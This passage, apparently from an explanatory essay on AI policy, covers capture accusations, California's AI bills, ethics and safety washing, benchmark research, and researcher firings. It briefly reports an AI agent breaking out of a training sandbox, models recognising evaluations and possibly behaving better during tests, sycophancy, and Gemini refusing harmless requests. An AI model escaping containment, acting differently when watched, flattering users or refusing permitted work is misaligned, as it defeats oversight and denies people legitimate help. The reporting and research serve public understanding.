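Critics who make this charge can point to the executives' own proposals. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by July 2026, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had all published detailed and remarkably similar proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. These rivals may agree because they see the same danger, or because they would all benefit from rules that keep new competitors out.

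### Sacks against Anthropic

The best-known version of the charge came from the White House. On 13 October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic, published an essay that *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) identifies as "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". Clark compared himself to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but Clark thought that with AI the light would reveal real creatures. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* quotes his description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He said he was "deeply afraid" of where it was heading.

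David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, answered the next day on X. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

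Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. A week later Amodei published a long statement. Fortune (2025) reports that it rebutted what he called "inaccurate claims" and quoted Vice President JD Vance's remarks on AI against Sacks. Amodei also argued that Anthropic had no reason to damage startups, which were among its most important customers. He added that the California law Anthropic had just supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

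LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture firm had invested in it. Almost everyone in the dispute had a financial interest in the outcome, including Sacks, who invests professionally in the kind of company he said Anthropic was harming.

Clark's essay is poor evidence for the accusation. As 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* summarizes it, he wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. An essay written to exclude competitors would presumably have asked for a license or some other barrier. Sacks could reply that the essay might still frighten a legislator into voting for a bill later.

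Sacks's claim about the states is also hard to accept. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, on subjects such as fake sexual images, automated hiring and the use of AI by government agencies. Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by automated systems, which many businesses disliked, had nothing to do with catastrophe. Anthropic lobbied openly on a few bills about advanced models and opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, which is the kind of action Carpenter and Moss look for. But Sacks offered no evidence of intent and didn't show that the bills Anthropic supported favored it over startups.

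### Who pays the campaigners

Andreessen's essay also claimed that some of the Baptists were paid. Much of the funding is public record. The largest funder of AI safety work has been Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, whose money comes mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has given the field hundreds of millions of dollars, including more than $5 million to the Center for AI Safety in 2022. In 2023 Politico reported that it was funding a program that paid the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies.

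Some donors had a stake in Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor, as was Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who helps fund several safety groups. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025. People who hear that safety campaigners are independent of the industry have reason to feel misled when they learn of these ties, even if nobody broke a rule.

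These connections don't show that donors bought anyone's opinion. Donors look for people who already agree with them, so the money probably helps more sincere campaigners reach more people without changing what they think. This can distort public debate, because a legislator who hears from ten groups may not realize that one foundation supports eight of them. But a donor who wanted only to enrich Anthropic would have little reason to fund groups that want to stop companies like it from building more powerful models, and safety donors do support some groups like that.

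Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored California's 2024 bill. He had a conflict of interest because he had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools and could have gained business from the bill's audits. He resolved the conflict by giving up his shares after critics pointed it out. This financial sacrifice was evidence that he was sincere, though it didn't make the bill any better or worse.

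OpenAI pursued the donor theory during its lawsuit with Elon Musk. It subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticized it and asked about their funding, to find out whether Musk was funding them. Encode, a small group that had backed both California bills, denied that Musk funded it and accused OpenAI of intimidation.

### What the companies did in California

If safety laws protected large AI companies, those companies would probably support them. California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was a good test. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

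OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill would drive talent out of the state. Andreessen's firm, the startup investor Y Combinator, Ng and LeCun also opposed it, so the supposed victims of capture were on the same side as most of the supposed beneficiaries. Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his company, xAI.

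Anthropic first asked for changes, mainly to stop the state from enforcing detailed requirements before any harm had occurred. After Wiener made many of them, the company said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This fits neither side's story well. A company trying to burden its rivals would be unlikely to ask for a lighter bill, but a critic of the industry could fairly say that the most safety-minded lab had helped to weaken the bill.

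The bill largely spared small developers. A startup that modified someone else's model would have become responsible for it only after spending $10 million on the modification. Below that figure, the original developer would have remained responsible, which worried defenders of open models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly on the grounds that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

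A year later Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Few startups could afford to train such models. The main duties fall on those companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require a license or make developers liable for catastrophes, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation.

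Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI didn't, and urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed federal or European arrangements instead. Industry associations opposed the bill. Anthropic said that it and other leading labs already did most of what the bill required, so the law required little new work from it and might have required more from a less careful rival. That is an advantage, but over companies like Meta and xAI. SB 53 was, in the terms of the worked example, a light rule with a high threshold, about the least useful kind for keeping out startups.

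The two bills are strong evidence against the simple charge that large AI companies want safety laws because these laws exclude competitors. They are weaker evidence against a subtler version, in which a company might support regulation in general but oppose every state bill that would bind it, hoping for a federal law it can help write. OpenAI's conduct in 2024 and 2025 fits this version, but it also fits a sincere preference for one national rule over fifty state ones.

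### What the political committees wanted

In August 2025 Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political committee that raised about $125 million by the end of the year. The committee supports a single national policy on AI instead of differing state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress, who had sponsored a state safety law similar to SB 53. Some of the advertisements against him attacked his former employer's work for the immigration authorities and had little to do with AI. Meta set up separate committees to support industry-friendly state candidates.

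In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safety rules (and is unrelated to the London polling firm Public First). A critic like Sacks can cite the gift as proof that Anthropic wants regulation badly enough to pay for it. But the side seeking fewer rules had raised six times as much, and most of the money from large AI interests went to that side.

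This looks more like the corrosive capture that Carpenter and Moss describe than the kind Stigler described. They say that overriding state rules with national ones was a favorite means of deregulation under President George W. Bush. Congress had already considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. A weak national law isn't proof of capture either, since many people sincerely think that fifty sets of rules would be worse than one. But the public wants independent standards by a wide margin, so a committee that spends heavily to defeat the politicians who sponsor them has more to justify than a company that endorses them.

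OpenAI's position is especially awkward. In April 2026 it published policy ideas that some critics called a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the document was "a real improvement" on earlier ones and liked its suggestions on audits and incident reporting (Fortune, 2026). He also pointed to Leading the Future. Brockman was a leading donor to it, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was reportedly a driving force behind it.

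### Limits agreed among rivals

On 30 November 2026 Brockman and Altman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

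The proposed measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step. A lower score means the model predicts text better. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. But Altman and Brockman didn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the agreement.

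The companies can point to evidence that their safety concerns are sincere. In September OpenAI suspended the training and testing of its strongest models after an agent broke out of a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. According to Constantin, the company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Outside the companies, an appeal published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September had also called on all the leading labs to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify, in addition to government action.

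The case for an agreement is that no lab can safely slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard model from game theory. Suppose two labs can each race or hold back. Each gets a payoff of 2 if both race and 3 if both hold back. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), so both race and get 2. With an enforceable agreement, both would hold back and get 3.

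The same payoffs also describe two gas stations deciding whether to cut their prices. Each would like to undercut the other, but both would earn more if neither did, and an agreement not to undercut would be illegal price-fixing. Because the game leaves out everyone except the players, it can't be used to distinguish a safety pact from a cartel. The gas stations' extra profit comes from drivers. If AI labs hold back, their gain could come from a lower risk of catastrophe, which benefits everyone, or from spending less on training while customers wait longer for better products.

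Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust complaint by customers, which alleges that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development and may have harmed paying subscribers. The complaint was reported on 21 September, nine days after Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown. The plaintiffs would have to show that the companies made an agreement, and executives can praise one another's essays without having made one. Still, the suit shows why labs want legal protection. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would create a narrow antitrust exemption for labs that share information about threats. Exempting an agreement to hold back products would go much further than this bill does.

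The November proposal would be an unusual cartel. A cartel needs an agreed limit, a way to catch cheats and a way to punish them, and Altman and Brockman specified none of these. Unlike an entry barrier, a ceiling on the best models would help weaker competitors catch up. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the text of the proposal, also praises competition for giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

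That could change with the details. If proving adequate safeguards cost hundreds of millions of dollars, only the incumbents could afford to pass each limit. If the labs set the limits themselves, they could set the first one just above their own best models. OpenAI has already chosen a measure and published its own scores on it. The cartel interpretation would be much less plausible if an outside body had the power to set the limits and inspect the labs, especially if the labs were forbidden to discuss prices, customers or release dates.

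OpenAI says it wants public rules as well. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, calls for international standards with common measurements and incident reports, and the company has said elsewhere that shared standards should cover when development should slow or stop. A law of that kind would bind OpenAI whether or not its rivals kept their word. Brockman could support such a law through the political committee he already funds. If the committee instead kept working to defeat the sponsors of such laws, his proposal for voluntary limits would look more like a way to avoid binding rules.

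## Ethics washing and safety washing

Critics accuse an organization of ethics washing when it uses ethics statements or ethics bodies to look responsible while avoiding binding limits. Safety washing means presenting ordinary product work or weak commitments as progress on safety. Both terms are modeled on "greenwashing". Scholl's *Safetywashing* (2022) illustrates greenwashing with the oil company Chevron, which by his account spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and many millions on television advertisements about it.

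Scholl adds that greenwashing often does some good, and that some of the people behind it sincerely care. Hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels probably save a little water. But the accusation is that a company takes credit for more than it did, so the company can't answer it just by showing that it did some good or meant well.

### Ethics in place of law

In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) argued that ethics was becoming the new "industry self-regulation". He traced the term "ethics washing" to a May 2018 talk by Chris Marsden. As an example, he described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved and blamed the British government for DeepMind receiving 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

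Wagner proposed minimum conditions for taking an ethical framework seriously, rather than abandoning ethics. Its developers should involve outsiders early and regularly, accept independent oversight, explain their decisions, and justify choosing some values over others. The framework also must not replace legal rights, and it should state what happens when it conflicts with the law. Outsiders can check most of these conditions without knowing anyone's motives, so applying them is more useful than asking whether the company is sincere.

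The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who made the accusation of ethics washing, belonged to the 52-member expert group that wrote the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. In *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, an abridged version of his article published by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he calls the guidelines vague, short-sighted and "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best in the world on the subject. Times Higher Education reported that he defined ethics washing as cultivating ethical debate to delay or avoid regulation.

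The dispute was partly about "red lines", uses of AI that the guidelines would have ruled out. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports that Ursula Pachl, another member of the group, said the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope had made sure the phrase was removed. The lobbyist declined to comment. A section on long-term risks, which Metzinger had helped write, disappeared too.

The guidelines did not replace a law, even if the industry hoped they would. The Commission proposed binding rules in April 2021, and the AI Act of 2024 prohibits some uses, including certain kinds of social scoring. The guidelines may have delayed the law, but it is equally possible that two years of argument about ethics helped officials write it.

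### When the accusation goes too far

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepted that companies were using the word "ethics" to resist regulation. But she worried that critics had started to treat moral philosophy itself as a public relations exercise or an ivory-tower distraction from politics, which she called "ethics bashing". In her view, ethics is a way of examining what people do, which includes asking whether a company should be allowed to regulate itself.

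The blog post *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) calls it naive to think that "techno-capitalists" have a legitimate interest in ethics, and says that companies typically hire ethicists to rubber-stamp their projects. That may be true of many of these jobs, but it doesn't show that an ethicist's argument is wrong, and anyone who says a company ought to accept limits is also making an ethical argument. *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (Harcourt, 2026) adds that criticizing AI can become a way for people to avoid their own responsibility for the values these systems embody.

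### Measuring safety washing

Developers often support safety claims with scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether those scores measured anything other than general ability. If the scores measured only general ability, a company could raise its "safety" score by training a larger model and announce the increase as progress on safety.

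The researchers collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and commonsense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted mix of tests on which the models differed most. That mix accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it to calculate a capability score for each model. Finally, they compared the models' capability rankings with their rankings on each safety benchmark, after reversing some scales so that a higher score always meant safer.

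The comparison used Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the gap between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models are in the same order on both lists, except that the second and third swap places. Two models have a gap of 1, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. The correlation ranges from 100% for identical orders to −100% for exactly opposite orders.

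For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
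| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting users' tricks to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks mostly tracked general ability. On others, more capable models did worse. They were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and their answers showed more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

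The paper's best example concerns calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure, while another is right 90% of the time and always says 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The first model scores 0.24 and the second 0.09, so the more accurate model appears better at judging its own limits. Among chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration.

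A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. A more knowledgeable model repeats fewer myths, which benefits its users. It is safety washing to present that benefit as the result of safety work when a bigger model would have brought it anyway. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting one part of BBQ, a bias test, as a safety result. In that part, the text supplies the answer to each question, and BBQ's creators had included it only for comparison with the ambiguous questions. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

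The study covered 26 models, so a correlation of up to about 39% in either direction could easily be chance. Many of its authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, and several of the benchmarks that passed came from the center's own researchers, though so did ETHICS, which failed badly. The results describe models from early 2024 and can't be assumed to hold for those of 2026. The paper suggests that some older tests of resistance to trick questions may once have measured something separate from ability, but had stopped doing so by the time of the study.

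*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that recognizes a test might behave better during it, so even a benchmark that doesn't track ability could make a model look safer than it is. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks of all kinds and found that only 16% came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Some of what looks like safety washing may therefore be carelessness about measurement that is common in the field.

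One commenter on *Beware safety washing*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks safety washing is harder to expose than greenwashing. Anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions, but experts don't agree on the right approach to AI safety.

### Google's council and its break with Gebru

Outsiders can learn more from a company's conduct. They can ask whether a gesture requires the company to give anything up, whether anyone else can check it, and how easily the company can undo it.

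On 26 March 2019, Google announced an eight-member outside council to advise it on AI. The council was due to meet four times that year and had no power to stop a product. Thousands of employees and supporters signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people. Another member resigned, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. Critics treated this as proof of ethics washing, but because the council collapsed over its membership, nobody learned whether Google would have listened to it.

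Timnit Gebru's case is more revealing, because it involved a conflict between research and Google's business. Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team and had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models, which Google was building. In late 2020 managers asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions, including being told who had reviewed the paper, and said she would arrange a date to leave if they weren't met. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper left out relevant work and did not meet the company's standard for publication.

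Hiring Gebru, a well-known critic, was a real risk for Google and better evidence of sincerity than a panel that never met, but the company could reverse the decision in a day. In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company.

### Promises that companies rewrote

Companies have also changed their written promises. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. In April OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to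 check that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Anthropic's case attracted more attention because safety was central to its image. In its 2023 policy, the company had promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready. In May 2025 it released a model under the stricter safeguards that the policy required, though about a week earlier it had narrowed the range of thieves its security had to withstand. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to stop training. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors kept going. In the new policy, Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk, with outside review of some of them.

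The change may have been sincere. The 2023 policy could have been wrong, and Amodei's later plan for a joint slowdown rests on the same belief that one company can't usefully stop alone. But a promise to stop requires no sacrifice until the company has to keep it, and Anthropic withdrew this one before outsiders could see it do so, which taught them that such policies last only as long as the company agrees with them.

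Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish any major change to their safety framework within 30 days and give their reasons. The law also forbids materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. It doesn't prevent a company from weakening its policy.

### OpenAI's three researchers

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They published a letter about their dismissal on 8 October. The next day OpenAI replied that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

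The researchers gave a different account. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

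More details came out later in the month. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Altman from 20 House Democrats. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research. The three researchers denied ever sharing confidential information outside the company. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs, and that the firings followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. OpenAI therefore had reason to worry about spies, though not necessarily about these three researchers.

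OpenAI could have acted this way to protect its secrets or to punish dissent. Disappearing messages don't show which, since both a leaker and someone who fears retaliation might use them. OpenAI could make its account easier to check by letting an independent reviewer see the evidence. Even a justified dismissal may make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator, as the three said they feared.

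The lawmakers had a stronger complaint, because documents could confirm or refute it. Citing *The New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives had replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. OpenAI didn't mention the warnings when it answered an earlier congressional letter on 31 August. On the day the lawmakers sent the new letter, the company said its new monitoring system had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of the incident. That is evidence of better monitoring, but it comes from a company test on a known incident.

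### Letting outsiders in

In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff the employee-like access that Amodei had promised in September. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Korbak said he had lost his job over the way he talked to one of these four groups.

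METR's access soon led to findings that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. In November, METR said that the company's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word instead of Anthropic's, which is still an improvement for people who distrust AI companies more than non-profits.

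The comparison with bank examiners is generous to the companies. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't send them away or cross out parts of their findings. The AI companies' arrangements are voluntary, and for now the main thing that deters a company from withdrawing evaluators' access is the embarrassment it would cause, especially after a critical report. A law requiring access would make the company's sincerity irrelevant, because the evaluators would stay whether or not the company wanted them.

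### Do statements and labels raise trust?

People say that outside checks would reassure them. In a 2023 survey of more than 17,000 people in 17 countries by the University of Queensland and the accounting firm KPMG, about three in four said they would be more willing to trust AI systems if assurance mechanisms were in place. The finding is weaker evidence because KPMG sells assurance services and people are not very good at predicting their own reactions.

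In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski, Michaela Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people, then surveyed 302, chosen to match the census, about low-stakes and high-stakes uses of AI. A certification label significantly raised trust and willingness to use the system in both cases, with a larger effect when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy more readily than doubts about how well a system worked. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the study tested certification rather than a company's praise of its own ethics.

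A label can earn trust that its holder doesn't deserve. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites that carried a seal from TRUSTe, a privacy certifier, with sites that didn't. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. TRUSTe checked applicants only lightly, so the seal was most attractive to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways. Sites with a stricter program's seal were somewhat more likely to be trustworthy. People may also treat the existence of a document as a promise. In a 2014 Pew survey, 52% of American internet users wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy must keep all their information confidential.

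Ethics codes may not change much inside companies either. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from their field. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computing. This instruction made no measurable difference to participants' decisions.

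A company whose conduct contradicts its statements can end up worse off than if it had said nothing. The marketing scholars Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz tested this in *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), using an invented company. Participants thought the company more hypocritical if it announced its good intentions before its bad behavior came to light than if it announced them afterwards. Breaking a vague promise did less damage than breaking a specific one. This gives cautious companies a reason to write vague guidelines like those Metzinger complained about, even though specific promises are more useful to the public.

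In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), the psychologist Jillian Jordan and colleagues found that people judged hypocrites more harshly than people who simply lied about their own good behavior. But participants largely forgave those who condemned a fault and admitted that they sometimes committed it too. The experiments concerned individuals and an invented company, and did not measure how much trust an AI company gains from an ethics statement or loses by breaking it. If the pattern holds, OpenAI would lose less trust by giving advance notice that it might relax its rules than Anthropic lost by withdrawing a firm promise, although Anthropic's promise was better while it lasted.

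## "Safety" and "ethics" heard as censorship or paternalism

People who accuse a company of safety washing think its limits are too weak. Others complain that the limits work too well and are aimed at the user. Some of these critics object on political grounds, because they hear "safety" and "ethics" as polite names for progressive values or for suppressing speech. The rest have no political complaint but dislike a machine treating them like children.

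### From "trust and safety" to Gemini

The political suspicion predates chatbots. Social media companies call the departments that remove posts and suspend accounts "trust and safety" teams. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop, a decision its chief executive soon admitted was wrong. In January 2021 it banned Donald Trump. Before either event, 90% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that social media sites probably censored political views on purpose.

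Unequal treatment doesn't prove political bias. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that Twitter users who had shared pro-Trump hashtags before the 2020 election were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those who had shared pro-Biden hashtags. But the pro-Trump group had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even according to ratings by politically balanced groups of ordinary people. A rule against misinformation could have produced the gap in suspensions without any political intent.

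People who agree that a post is false may still disagree about whether it should be removed. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (2023), Ruth Appel, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that even Republicans who agreed that a headline was false were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed, and more than twice as likely to call its removal censorship. A company therefore doesn't answer their objection by proving that a post is false.

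In February 2024 Google gave these critics an example from AI. Its Gemini chatbot's new tool for making pictures of people produced historical figures of the wrong race, including what Fortune (2024) described as racially diverse Nazis. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* that Google paused the tool as critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke".

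Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, so that a request for football players wouldn't always show players of only one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Co-founder Sergey Brin mostly blamed inadequate testing.

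The images of racially diverse Nazis support Google's claim that the images were a mistake, since no supporter of diversity would have asked for them. But the mistake came from Google's deliberate choice to vary the race and sex of the people shown, which users hadn't asked for and couldn't see. Critics were right that Google had built a value into the product, even if it never meant to rewrite history.

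### When a limit is a value judgment

Almost every limit on an AI system rests on some value. A chatbot that won't explain how to make nerve gas reflects the belief that mass murder is wrong, which isn't a distinctively progressive belief. The complaint that a limit is political is stronger when informed people disagree about the value behind it, especially if the limit affects what adults may read or say rather than what they can do to others.

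Sometimes a company can't avoid taking a position, because leaving a model's output alone is also a choice. Suppose 40% of a country's doctors are women, but women appear in only 20% of the pictures labeled "doctor" in a model's training data. When a user asks for a picture of a doctor, the model could draw a woman 20% of the time to match its data, 40% to match the profession, or 50% to match the population. A request for a Viking is different because there is a historical fact to get right, so Gemini's failure with Vikings doesn't settle what it should draw when somebody asks for a doctor.

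Double standards are easier to test, because anyone can send a chatbot two requests that differ only in the group they mention and compare the answers. If the chatbot praises one race's achievements but refuses to praise another's, the company has a value judgment to defend, whatever it calls the filter.

### Paris, and two institutes with new names

US Vice President Vance told an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety" (Vance, *Remarks*, 2025). He wanted to talk about opportunity, and promised that nobody would turn American AI into a tool for "authoritarian censorship". He connected the subject to social media by attacking European rules on online misinformation. Mannes, in *The Veep Speaks AI, but to whom?*, quotes his reference to image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and America's First World War soldiers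 as women. Vance called this ridiculous but said there was a lesson in it.

The Washington Times (2025) quoted Vance's line that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the AI future. The free-market R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed his speech as a rejection of "speech-limiting" regulation. But Vance didn't reject every kind of safety. In the conservative column *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, Hodges (2025) noted his assurance that not all safety concerns "go out the window". Vance objected to stopping an adult from reading "an opinion that the government thinks is misinformation", which he distinguished from protecting a child from an online predator, though both can be called safety.

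Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Yet Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work "won't change". In a letter released by UK Parliament (2025), he added that the name matched what the public expected of such a body.

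In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) reconciled the two claims by saying that the team had always had these priorities and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. But when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in October 2023, he said it would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who feared that nobody would now deal with a whole range of harms.

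Only the timing suggests that Britain wanted to please Washington. Kyle's statement still included the most speculative danger, warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, issued on 3 June 2025, Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

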